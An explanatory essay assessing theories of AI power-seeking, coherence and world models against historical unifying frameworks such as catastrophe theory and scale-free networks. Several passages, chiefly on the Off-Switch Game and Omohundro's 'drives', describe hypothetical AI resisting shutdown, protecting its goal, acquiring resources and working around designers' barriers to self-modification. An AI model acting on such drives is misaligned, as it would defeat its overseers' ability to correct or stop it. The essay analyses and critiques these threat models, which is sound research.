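# Lessons from failed unifying frameworks for theories of optimization and agency in AI risk

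## What theories of optimizers and agents claim about advanced AI

Theories of optimization and agency describe systems that steer towards some outcomes and away from others, whatever the systems are made of. They draw on decision theory, control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Economists and engineers have used such theories for decades. Since about 2008, a smaller group of researchers has also used them to predict, before anyone has built very capable AI, how it would behave.

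These theories are appealing because nobody can run an experiment on a machine far more capable than any that exists. If a property follows from capability itself, such a machine should have it regardless of who builds it and for what task, and people can prepare for it. Several prominent arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic rely on properties of this sort, so it matters whether the reasoning behind them is sound.

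### The basic concepts

An optimizer is a system that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes. A thermostat is a weak optimizer that brings rooms from many different starting temperatures to about twenty degrees. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on goals and information. A system can be both, but natural selection is only an optimizer, because it optimizes organisms without choosing anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that a language model on its own is not much of an agent. A program built around the model can be one if it takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

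The remaining definitions use a small office robot as an example. It is always in one of three states: at the counter serving coffee, at the dock recharging, or Off. From the counter or the dock, it can stay where it is, go to the other place, or enter Off. It cannot leave Off. When it tries to go from the dock to the counter, it succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise something blocks the way and it remains at the dock. A description of this kind, made up of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state, and rewards, is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

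A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. "At the dock, head for the counter; at the counter, stay" is a policy. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, such as 1 for each minute at the counter and 0 for each minute elsewhere, and engineers use it either to define the task or to train the system. The optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward. Theorists usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With a factor close to 1, rewards in the distant future count for nearly as much as immediate ones.

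Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one on a task. Suppose the task is to get from the dock to the counter within two moves. The best policy sets out at once, tries again if something blocks the way, and succeeds 99 times in 100. A policy that spends the first move charging before setting out succeeds 90 times in 100, so its regret is nine percentage points.

A utility function is also a set of numbers, but these represent how an agent ranks outcomes. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose the robot's utilities are 1 for the counter, 0.4 for the dock and 0 for Off, and its battery is so low that a trip to the counter has an even chance of ending in Off. The trip's expected utility is half of 1 plus half of 0, or 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 for charging, so a maximizer makes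 the trip. If the chance of arriving were only three in ten, the trip's expected utility would be 0.3, and the maximizer would charge. The definition restricts how an agent pursues its ends, but as Tarsney points out, it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

Reward is part of the task or training set-up and is distinct from utility, which describes the resulting agent. A robot that engineers rewarded for serving coffee may end up ranking outcomes by something other than whether coffee is served, or have no stable ranking at all.

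### Three universal claims

The best-known claim is that powerful optimizers will seek power. It is usually called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the idea famous, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave it a slogan, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, because being switched off would interfere with almost any task.

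The robot example can make that precise. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to its three states, each giving a different reward function. A robot that maximizes its average reward over the long run goes to the state with reward 3 and stays there. That state is Off in two of the six cases, and in the other four the best policy avoids Off. With eight more rooms where the robot could settle, Off is the best state in only one out of every eleven arrangements. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this type for a broad class of Markov decision processes. Roughly, if the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the options available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second.

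In that work, the "power" of a state is, with some adjustments, the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in Off gets 0.5 on average. A robot at the dock can still choose among three places, and the largest of three such numbers averages 0.75. The dock therefore has more power than Off, even though being there gives the robot no control over anyone else.

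The claim about consistent preferences is similar. Suppose the robot prefers serving in the kitchen to serving in the lobby, the lobby to the office, and the office to the kitchen. Each move uses a little battery, so after three moves the robot is back where it started with less charge, and ready to go round again. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a version with taxi rides between three Californian cities, taken from Omohundro. The proposed generalization is that any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that some available alternative is certain to beat. If that is right, and if powerful systems do not keep wasting resources like this, then they will look like expected utility maximizers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay from the same website, addresses the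 obvious challenge of why an AI would bother with a formalism that happens to be popular in textbooks. The hoped-for answer is that an agent that departs from the formalism does worse by its own standards.

The remaining claim is that capable agents contain world models. People use the term loosely, and the examples in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) include predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. Here it means information in a system that is enough to predict the effects of the system's actions. For the robot, that information includes the figure of nine in ten for the trip to the counter.

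It is not obvious that a capable agent needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from loops of sensing and acting, with no internal representation. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent has limited regret on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, an observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's policy.

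The method estimates the probabilities an agent acts on by offering it pairs of tasks and recording which it chooses. Suppose each of the coffee robot's trips from the dock has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the observer doesn't know this. Before making ten trips, the robot must commit to either at least nine successes or at most eight. A competent robot chooses at least nine, which has a chance of about 74 per cent. Offered a choice between all ten and at most nine, it chooses at most nine, because all ten trips succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the chance of success on a single trip is somewhere near 90 per cent, without examining the robot's internals. More trips give a more precise estimate. The claim is that the policy carries this information, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the method does not show the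 agent using it to plan.

### Theorem, application and forecast

Each of these claims is made both as mathematics and as a prediction about machines, and people often move from one to the other too quickly. A theorem follows from stated assumptions, and if the proof is correct, no experiment can refute it. Applying the theorem to a real system requires evidence that the system satisfies those assumptions. A forecast is a claim about what AI will do, for instance that future systems will resist being switched off. It may be wrong even if the theorem is correct, and it may come true for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

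Turner and colleagues prove theorems about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that optimal policies which give great weight to the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This may be true, but it needs separate support, because the robot's six reward functions don't involve other agents or resources.

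Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly divides the power claim into three. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the coffee robot illustrates only this one. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. This does not follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the rest to one of them. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own projects, for example, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it. The catastrophic forecast requires the strongest claim, that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

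*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows how much a single assumption can matter. It analyses a robot with an off switch that a human can press and the robot can disable. If the robot takes its reward function for granted, it has an incentive to disable the switch, except in the special case of a perfectly rational human. If it is instead uncertain what the outcome is worth, and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about that, it can have an incentive to leave the switch alone. Both robots maximize expected utility. Which of them a given AI system resembles depends on how people designed and trained it, so further proofs cannot settle the question.

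Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the power claim than Thorstad, assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and calls this a substantive assumption. Under that assumption, Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but limited predictive use, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

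People disagree about what the theorem on consistent preferences states. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* collects earlier writers' versions, including the claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or wastes resources, and argues that no such theorem exists. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. It also notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since some utility function ranks that history highest. On this view, a robot that circles between kitchen, lobby and office all day may be a perfect maximizer of circling. Coherence alone therefore doesn't support the forecast that advanced AI will pursue far-reaching aims in the outside world, which also requires a premise about which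 utility functions are likely.

The world-model theorem has the most explicit assumptions of the three, and the coffee robot fails one of them. Richens and colleagues require that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the transition probabilities stay fixed, and that every state is reachable from every other. A permanent Off state violates the last condition, but the power result's conclusion about shutdown depends on Off being permanent. If the robot can leave Off at will, the world-model theorem may apply, but entering Off no longer removes any of the robot's options. Anyone who cites both theorems about the same machine therefore has to explain how both apply. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the world-model result to agents that see only part of their environment. The result still doesn't cover some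 skilled systems. A second theorem in the original paper shows that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action need not have learned any of the transition probabilities.

### The question and the three answers

Researchers have tried before to find laws that cover very different systems. A unifying framework explains many such systems with one abstract structure, and the twentieth century produced several. General systems theory sought principles common to organisms, machines and societies. Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that its promoters applied to sudden change in subjects as varied as ships and prison riots. Both contained real insights, but people claimed more for them than their theorems and tests supported. Their history provides six warning signs to look for in other theories.

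Like these predecessors, theories of optimization and agency are ambitious: they use an abstract structure to make predictions about very different systems, from a chess program to a future machine more intelligent than the people who built it. It is unclear whether they overreach in the same way or have better theorems and tests to support them.

Defenders of the universal claims reply that the theories are better supported, because any process that selects systems for results will tend to weed out those that waste resources, give up their options or misjudge the effects of their actions. Sceptics, including Thorstad on the question of power, reply that the existing arguments are much too weak to support the forecasts based on them. Others would stop looking for laws that cover all optimizers and instead study how particular kinds of training shape particular systems. Apollo Research's *Toward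 a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach, with a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

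## Past unifying frameworks and the warning signs they left

Most twentieth-century frameworks that overreached went wrong when people applied sound results to subjects where nobody had checked that they held. This makes them a closer comparison for theories of optimization, which also start from proofs, than pseudoscience would be.

### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory deals with gradual causes that have sudden effects, such as a slowly growing load that makes a beam snap into a new shape. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and published a book on it in 1972. It applies to systems that settle wherever some quantity, such as energy, is lowest. Outside conditions, called controls, determine where the low points are. According to Thom's theorem, the typical sudden changes in a system with no more than four controls take only seven basic forms, even if the system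 has a great many variables.

The most widely used form is the cusp, which has two controls, a and b. The state of the system, x, settles at the bottom of a valley in the curve

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax,

where the slope, x³ − bx − a, is zero. If b is negative there is only one valley, and x moves smoothly as a changes. If b is 3, there can be two. Suppose a starts at −3, which puts the only valley at about x = −2.1, and then slowly rises. A second valley soon opens, but a ridge separates the two and the system stays where it is. When a reaches 2, the system's own valley flattens out at x = −1, and the system falls into the other one, at x = 2. Lowering a does not undo the jump at the same point. The system stays in the upper valley until a is down to −2, and then drops from x = 1 to x = −2. When a is 0, therefore, the state could be about −1.7 or about 1.7, depending on what happened before.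 On a map of a against b, the two lines of jump points draw together as b falls and meet at zero in a sharp point, which gives the cusp its name.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman was the chief promoter of catastrophe theory. His 1976 Scientific American article, *Catastrophe Theory*, used the cusp to model a dog torn between rage and fear. Following the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, Zeeman judged rage by how far the dog opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and fear by how far it flattens its ears. The state x runs from retreat through neutrality to attack. Roughly, a is how much rage exceeds fear, and b is the combined strength of the two. An angry dog that grows more frightened keeps attacking for a while, then suddenly flees. A frightened dog that grows angrier cowers for a while, then suddenly attacks. A dog that is both very angry and very frightened will either attack or retreat,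 and is least likely to behave neutrally. Zeeman applied the same folded surface to quarrels, self-pity, stock-market crashes and war.

Zeeman also built a machine that the cusp describes very well. It is a cardboard disk on a pivot, with two rubber bands attached near the edge. The far end of one band is fixed, and the experimenter moves the far end of the other. In most places the disk turns smoothly, but in some it suddenly swings round, and marking those places traces a diamond made of four cusps. The machine minimizes the energy in the stretched rubber, which is easy to calculate. Nobody had found such a quantity for the dog. Zeeman used likelihood instead, assuming that the dog adopts whichever behaviour is most likely, and supposed that unknown mechanisms in the brain play the role of the rubber bands.

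Zeeman admitted that the result was "a phenomenological model only" and did not yet explain the dog's behaviour. But later in the same article, he wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". Thom's theorem does not support that claim, because it covers only processes that minimize or maximize something and have few enough controls, and nobody had shown that the behaviour of dogs or governments meets those conditions.

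Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used Isnard and Zeeman's model of war as their main example. The model's control variables are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting. When both are high, the public splits into hawks and doves, and a government that follows public opinion may make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war. Sussmann and Zahler objected that the catastrophes in such models only restate that discontinuities exist. They also called the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, and argued that simpler mathematics would work better.

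Zeeman deduced the folded surface in his catastrophe theory model of aggression from the observation that angry, frightened dogs either attack or flee. The model's conclusion, that dogs switch suddenly between attack and flight, restates that observation. Thom's theorem adds little. It classifies shapes only up to smooth stretching and bending, so it can't be used to predict how much fear will make a given dog run.

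Having seven forms also gave modellers room to adjust. The cusp version of the war model has two camps and no possibility of compromise. To allow for a party that favours negotiation, Zeeman added two more controls and moved to the "butterfly", a form that allows three kinds of behaviour. Since the theory can accommodate one, two or three camps, counting the camps can't refute it. Some of Zeeman's other claims were more open to refutation. For fish that defend a nest, the cusp implies that a fish stops fleeing and turns to fight at a point closer to its nest than the point where it gives up chasing an intruder. A diver could measure both distances and show this to be false.

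The only evidence for some of the quantities in these models was the behaviour itself. Zeeman treated a mood such as self-pity as an attractor, a state the brain returns to after a small disturbance. The evidence for the attractor was that the mood exists and is stable, which is what the attractor was supposed to explain. When modellers did measure a quantity separately, the measure could be arbitrary. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes Zeeman's model of riots at Gartree Prison in 1972. The model measured the prisoners' alienation by punishment plus segregation, and their tension by the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Rosser is broadly sympathetic to catastrophe theory but finds most of the criticism of that study valid.

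Rosser also discusses mathematical conditions that many applications ignored. Many economic models have no function that the system minimizes, and modellers often used time as a control, which the theory does not allow. Thom eventually agreed that the main criticism of the models' practical value was "in essence well founded", but defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying things. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, similarly conceded that the practical results were limited but argued that the theory was philosophically important.

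Rosser thinks the backlash went too far too. In 1977 Zahler and Sussmann dismissed Zeeman's stock-market model as unscientific because some of its traders follow trends instead of forming rational expectations. Ten years later the Dow Jones fell 22 per cent in a day, and models with trend-following traders are now common. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, noted that letters to *Nature* had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the 1977 critique. Some applications were also sound. Rosser cites a study of trout in the Great Lakes that used the theory to work out how to raise catches without causing a collapse, and models of regional trade that satisfied all the mathematical conditions. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* offers economists a step-by-step procedure but concludes that the theory has limited relevance to their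 subject.

Catastrophe theory has done best in physics. The bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool form where light rays bunch together, and Thom showed that stationary patterns of this kind can have only three kinds of singular point. This result rules out any other kind, and the function the theorem requires comes from the laws of optics.

### Information theory in psychology

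Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948 as a theory of communication. It measures the information in a message by the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it with efficient questioning. One of eight equally likely messages carries three bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is seldom a surprise. The theory also gives exact limits. If a noisy line flips one binary digit in ten at random, no code can reliably carry more than about 0.53 bits per digit sent, but some codes come arbitrarily close to that limit.

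Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. By that measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of Shakespeare, because each letter is harder to guess.

Psychologists adopted the theory within a few years, since people also receive signals and respond to them. Nelson, in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, lists pattern perception, the estimation of proportions and the timing of choices among its early successes. The best-known result came from the psychologist William Hick, who found in 1952 that each doubling of the number of alternatives adds about the same amount of time to a person's reaction, as one would expect if the person were a communication channel working at full capacity.

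The pattern is real, but *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of such applications, finds that the derivation needs assumptions that don't match the experiments. Shannon's limit applies to long messages, where the sender can collect many signals and encode them together before sending them. In experiments like Hick's, people have to respond to each signal as it comes. They are also poor at storing signals. In results included in the critique, sailors who had to respond to an earlier signal instead of the current one scored 99.4 per cent when it was one step back and 55 per cent when it was three steps back. According to the critique, psychologists still use the terms "encoding" and "capacity", though the words have lost their original meaning.

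Information theorists warned early that their theory was being overextended. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, complained that it had become a scientific bandwagon, with an extraordinary amount of publicity. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's warnings that the theory was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology or economics and had "certainly been sold, if not oversold". The engineer John Pierce, who had read widely in the psychological literature, called much of it "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" in a 1961 passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016).

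According to Nelson, the applications declined within a couple of decades. One reason was that researchers found it hard to measure how uncertain people feel, or to connect uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes seem to them. The decline didn't affect the theorems, which engineers still use to design codes.

### General systems theory

General systems theory was broader and had no central theorem to misapply. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy proposed it, and in the 1950s he, the economist Kenneth Boulding and others founded a society to promote it. The main evidence for laws common to all systems was that the same equations kept appearing in different sciences. For example, a bacterial colony in a dish and a chemical reaction that speeds itself up can follow the same S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster before levelling off.

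The resemblance between the colony and the reaction is real, but it follows from assuming that growth depends on present size and that there is a ceiling. Knowing that both are systems doesn't help anyone find out whether there is a ceiling in each case, or what sets it. The philosopher Roger Buck complained in 1956 that it was impossible to think of anything, or any collection of things, that would not count as a system. Boulding was aware of the danger and wrote in the same year that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing", though he hoped to find a useful level of generality short of that.

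Some of Bertalanffy's narrower work has lasted. Fisheries scientists still use the von Bertalanffy growth equation, according to which a fish's growth slows as it approaches a maximum length. They can estimate its constants from real fish, and the equation fits some species badly.

### Scale-free networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that in the World Wide Web, the network of actors who have appeared in films together, and an electrical power grid, most nodes have few links and a few have a great many. They proposed that the share of nodes with k links follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to k raised to a negative power. If the power is −3, nodes with 200 links are one eighth as common as nodes with 100, and the same ratio holds between 2,000 and 1,000. Physicists called such networks scale-free because this ratio is the same at every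 size.

Barabási and Albert also proposed a mechanism, in which networks grow and new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Over the next few years, researchers reported power laws in many other kinds of networks, including the chemical reactions in cells, and some wrote about the pattern as if it were close to a universal law.

Much of the early evidence was data that fell roughly along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A power law produces such a line, but other distributions can look nearly as straight over the range of the data. One is the log-normal distribution, which arises when many independent random factors multiply together.

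In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset used nearly a thousand networks to test the claim that real-world networks are commonly scale-free. They fitted a power law to the upper part of each network's degree distribution and checked whether data from a true power law would often fit as badly. They also compared the fit with four alternatives, including the log-normal. Only about 4 per cent of the networks met their strictest standard, which required a plausible fit, an exponent between −2 and −3, enough nodes to judge by, and no alternative that fitted better. About half showed no evidence of scale-free structure even by the loosest standard. For most of the networks, a log-normal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law.

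Barabási replied that the theory never implied that real networks follow a pure power law, since other processes also affect who links to whom. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues (2019) argued that the power law need only hold approximately, among the nodes with the most links. Using statistical methods for extreme values, they found that scale-free networks are not rare. Matteo Serafino and colleagues (2021) argued that the limited size of real networks often hides the pattern.

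These points are reasonable, because no network of a few thousand nodes will follow an ideal curve exactly. But a looser definition also makes the discovery less informative. Many processes can produce a few nodes with very many links, so finding such nodes is only weak evidence for Barabási and Albert's mechanism.

The distribution also determines less than people had hoped. Some physicists had inferred that the Internet depends on a few central hubs and would fall apart if someone attacked them. John Doyle and colleagues (2005) showed that networks with the same distribution of links per node can have their hubs in the middle or at the edge. In the Internet's router network, the routers with the most links tend to be near the edge, where losing one cuts off mainly local users.

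### A precise number from borrowed equations

In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada reported that people flourish if they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one, and no more than 11.6346. The lower figure came from equations the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. In that model, steady circulation becomes unstable when the heating passes a threshold, which is 24.7368 with the constants Lorenz used for illustration. Losada's rule for converting the heating value into a ratio of emotions amounts to subtracting 17 and multiplying by 3/8, which gives 2.9013.

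One of Lorenz's constants, a property of the fluid, is 10. If it were 12, the same calculation would put the threshold for human flourishing at about 3.2. Nobody had shown that emotions obey the equations of a heated fluid, let alone with those constants. Nick Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman published a detailed refutation in 2013, and the journal withdrew the modelling and the two thresholds. By then psychologists had cited the paper hundreds of times, and Fredrickson had written a popular book about a 3-to-1 ratio. Fredrickson accepted that the modelling was questionable but maintained that a higher ratio is good for people, which may be true but needs evidence that doesn't come from the model.

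### Six warning signs

Each of the errors in these cases can serve as a warning sign when people assess another framework.

| Warning sign | What goes wrong | A clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked assumptions | People apply a true theorem where nobody has shown that its assumptions hold | Thom's theorem in models with no known function to minimize |
| Shifting terms | A key word means one thing in the theorem and another in the conclusion | "Information" and "capacity" in psychology |
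| Fits any outcome | The framework can redescribe whatever happens and forbids nothing | "System" in general systems theory |
| No independent measurement | Researchers infer the central quantity only from the outcome that it should explain | The attractor behind self-pity |
| No rival tested | Researchers credit a pattern to the framework without comparing simpler explanations | Early power laws in networks |
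| Spread ahead of results | Adoption and public claims run ahead of successful predictions | Information theory in the 1950s, and the 2.9013 ratio |

The signs often occur together. If nobody can measure the central quantity separately, a modeller can adjust it afterwards to fit any outcome. A shift in a word's meaning can hide an unchecked assumption. Once psychologists spoke of a person's "capacity", for example, it was easy to forget that Shannon's limit applies to long encoded messages. Critics have raised similar objections to other general theories. They accuse the free-energy principle in neuroscience of fitting any behaviour, and they dispute the use of the word "model" in the good regulator theorem in cybernetics.

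A theory's spread ahead of its results is weaker evidence than the other five warning signs, because it concerns the theory's followers more than its content. It is mainly a reason to check for the other signs. Noll also quotes Pierce's remark that information theory is "not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it". Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory* reviewed potential applications of that theory for the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the review through its psychological, mathematical and statistical programmes. Such funding shows that a theory has become fashionable, but not whether it is right.

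### Frameworks that lasted

A sceptic with this list in 1900 could have made a good case against natural selection. Darwin had no correct account of inheritance. Herbert Spencer and others had already applied evolutionary ideas to economics and social policy, long before they had produced any results there. The best-known objection was that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. If the fittest are by definition those that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive, and it fits any outcome. As late as the 1970s, the philosopher Karl Popper described the theory as almost tautological, but he later retracted the criticism.

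Biologists answered the objection by measuring selection. The breeder's equation, which comes from the study of farm animals and crops, is

R = h² × S.

S is the difference in a trait's average between the animals that become parents and the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that parents pass on to their offspring, and researchers can estimate it by comparing the two generations. R is the predicted change in that average from one generation to the next.

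Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues studied the medium ground finch on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. During a severe drought in 1977, the birds ate most of the small, soft seeds, leaving large, hard ones that birds with deep beaks could crack more easily. About 85 per cent of the population disappeared. The average beak depth was 9.42 millimetres before the drought and 9.96 among the survivors, so S was 0.54. With a heritability of about 0.8, the equation predicts that the next generation's beaks will be 0.43 millimetres deeper than the old average, an increase of 4.6 per cent. The actual increase was between 4 and 5 per cent. Later work suggested a heritability closer to 0.65, which would predict an increase of 3.7 per cent.

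None of this is true by definition. The survivors might have had the same beaks as the birds that died, or their offspring might not have inherited the difference. The Grants also counted the seeds, which gave them a reason, independent of which birds survived, to expect deep beaks to help. After very heavy rain in 1983, small seeds became plentiful, and in the next dry period birds with smaller beaks did better. The breeder's equation can also fail. On the Scottish island of Hirta, wild Soay sheep became smaller over several decades, although larger sheep tended to survive better and size is partly heritable.

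For much of the nineteenth century, scientists had no independent way to measure atoms. They inferred the properties of atoms from the same chemical reactions and gases that atomic theory was meant to explain, and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald regarded atoms as a dispensable hypothesis. From 1908, Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance from the jittery movement of tiny grains in liquid. His result agreed with estimates from quite different phenomena, and Ostwald came to accept that atoms exist.

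In both cases the warning sign was real and the objection was fair at the time. The theories lasted because researchers eventually found measurements that could have contradicted them. A warning sign therefore describes the state of the evidence at a particular time. For a young theory, it may only mean that nobody has yet done the work of finding such measurements.

### Why a list drawn from failures misleads

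The six signs come from cases that people already regarded as failures or exaggerations. A list made this way can show that failed frameworks often had a certain feature, but not whether successful ones had it just as often.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that eight of ten failed frameworks had a certain warning sign, and so did six of ten successful ones. A new framework has the sign, and before checking for it, someone thought the framework equally likely to fail or succeed. The sign is 8/6 times as common among failures, so the odds of failure rise from even to 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57 per cent. Someone who had studied only the failures would probably be much more confident that the framework would fail. If the sign still appeared in eight of the failures but in only one of the successes, the odds would rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

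In the first version, the absence of the sign would be more informative than its presence. Two of the failures and four of the successes lack it, so not finding it moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of success.

Finding several signs may not be much stronger evidence than finding one, because the signs are not independent. A framework whose central quantity nobody can measure will usually also fit any outcome, and counting that as two signs counts much of the same evidence twice. If all six signs were independent and had the same invented strength, together they would move even odds to about 5.6 to 1. Overlapping signs would move them less.

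It would be hard to replace the invented figures with real ones, because many failed frameworks have left little trace and the ones people remember had unusually famous promoters. Hindsight also affects the scoring. A reader who knows what happened to catastrophe theory will see an excuse in Zeeman's admission that the dog model was only phenomenological. If the theory had succeeded, the same reader might admire the admission as scientific caution.

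It is also unclear what to count. Catastrophe theory worked for patterns of light but not for prison riots, and information theory worked far better for telephone lines than for psychology. It therefore makes more sense to assess each application separately than to judge a whole framework. The same applies to theories of optimization. An unchecked assumption can weaken one forecast without weakening a more modest prediction about a system where the assumptions have been checked.

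## The case that powerful optimizers share properties

People who expect powerful optimizers to share properties usually reason from what tasks require. If very different tasks have some requirements in common, systems that perform them well should also have something in common, whoever built them and however they work inside. The three main arguments for this are based on what is useful to almost any agent, what survives selection, and what happens as capability approaches its limits.

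### What almost any goal requires

Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, that even a robot that only plays chess could be dangerous. He thought it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether its designers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More time, matter and energy would let it play more games, so it has a reason to seek them. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would win fewer chess games if someone changed that goal to playing draughts. Improving its own software would help it in every later game, but it would need to study itself carefully first, because accidentally changing its goal could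 harm its chess in all those games too.

None of these steps depends on chess, so Omohundro concluded that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would have the same tendencies, or "drives". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, defines drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Designers can therefore try to counteract a drive, but Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would work. If designers denied a system access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a separate program to run the changed version.

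*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard form. An instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. The paper pairs this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, people can't count on a machine to adopt humane values just because it is very intelligent. But they may still be able to predict some of its behavior from its likely instrumental goals, without knowing its final goal.

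An agent with a modest goal may still want more and more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there really are 32. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each check halves that chance. After ten checks, the chance is about one in 100,000. An eleventh check would still raise the agent's expected utility slightly, so if extra resources have no downside for it and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking.

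Bostrom also gives many exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy, as long as others with the same goal survive. An agent may change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. It may also give up some of its intelligence. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them, or that arrives after equally capable rivals have taken what is available. Bostrom's most extreme forecast, of machines spreading through space and collecting matter indefinitely, concerns an agent with no serious rivals. He admits that competition between capable agents complicates these predictions in ways that nobody fully understands.

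The argument from usefulness therefore depends on several assumptions about the agent. Its goal has to extend into the future. It has to foresee that shutdown or a shortage of resources would interfere with that goal, and plan accordingly. It must not have other goals that outweigh the benefit, such as a strong preference for obeying the people who run it. The situation also matters, because a generally useful means may be useless or too risky in a particular case. Turner and colleagues' theorems are one attempt to state precisely what holds for "most goals".

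Tarsney identifies two further premises needed to argue that the result would be catastrophe. The first is that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before releasing an agent, that training has removed any default tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be difficult.

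### What selection leaves behind

The chess robot already has a goal and plans well. The argument from selection is meant to explain why real systems would develop these traits even if nobody designed them to.

Omohundro's version relies on competition. An agent with circular preferences wastes resources by its own standards, and others can profit from the weakness. Firms that lose money this way go bankrupt, and animals that make exploitable mistakes leave fewer offspring. Omohundro noted that competition removes only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can rewrite itself could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and fix those that take few resources to fix.

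Bostrom is more cautious about this. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities will lose money to a bookmaker who offers the right set of bets. But if the agent never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, it loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent. Whether selection removes a flaw therefore depends on whether the flaw puts agents at a disadvantage in the environment where they are selected.

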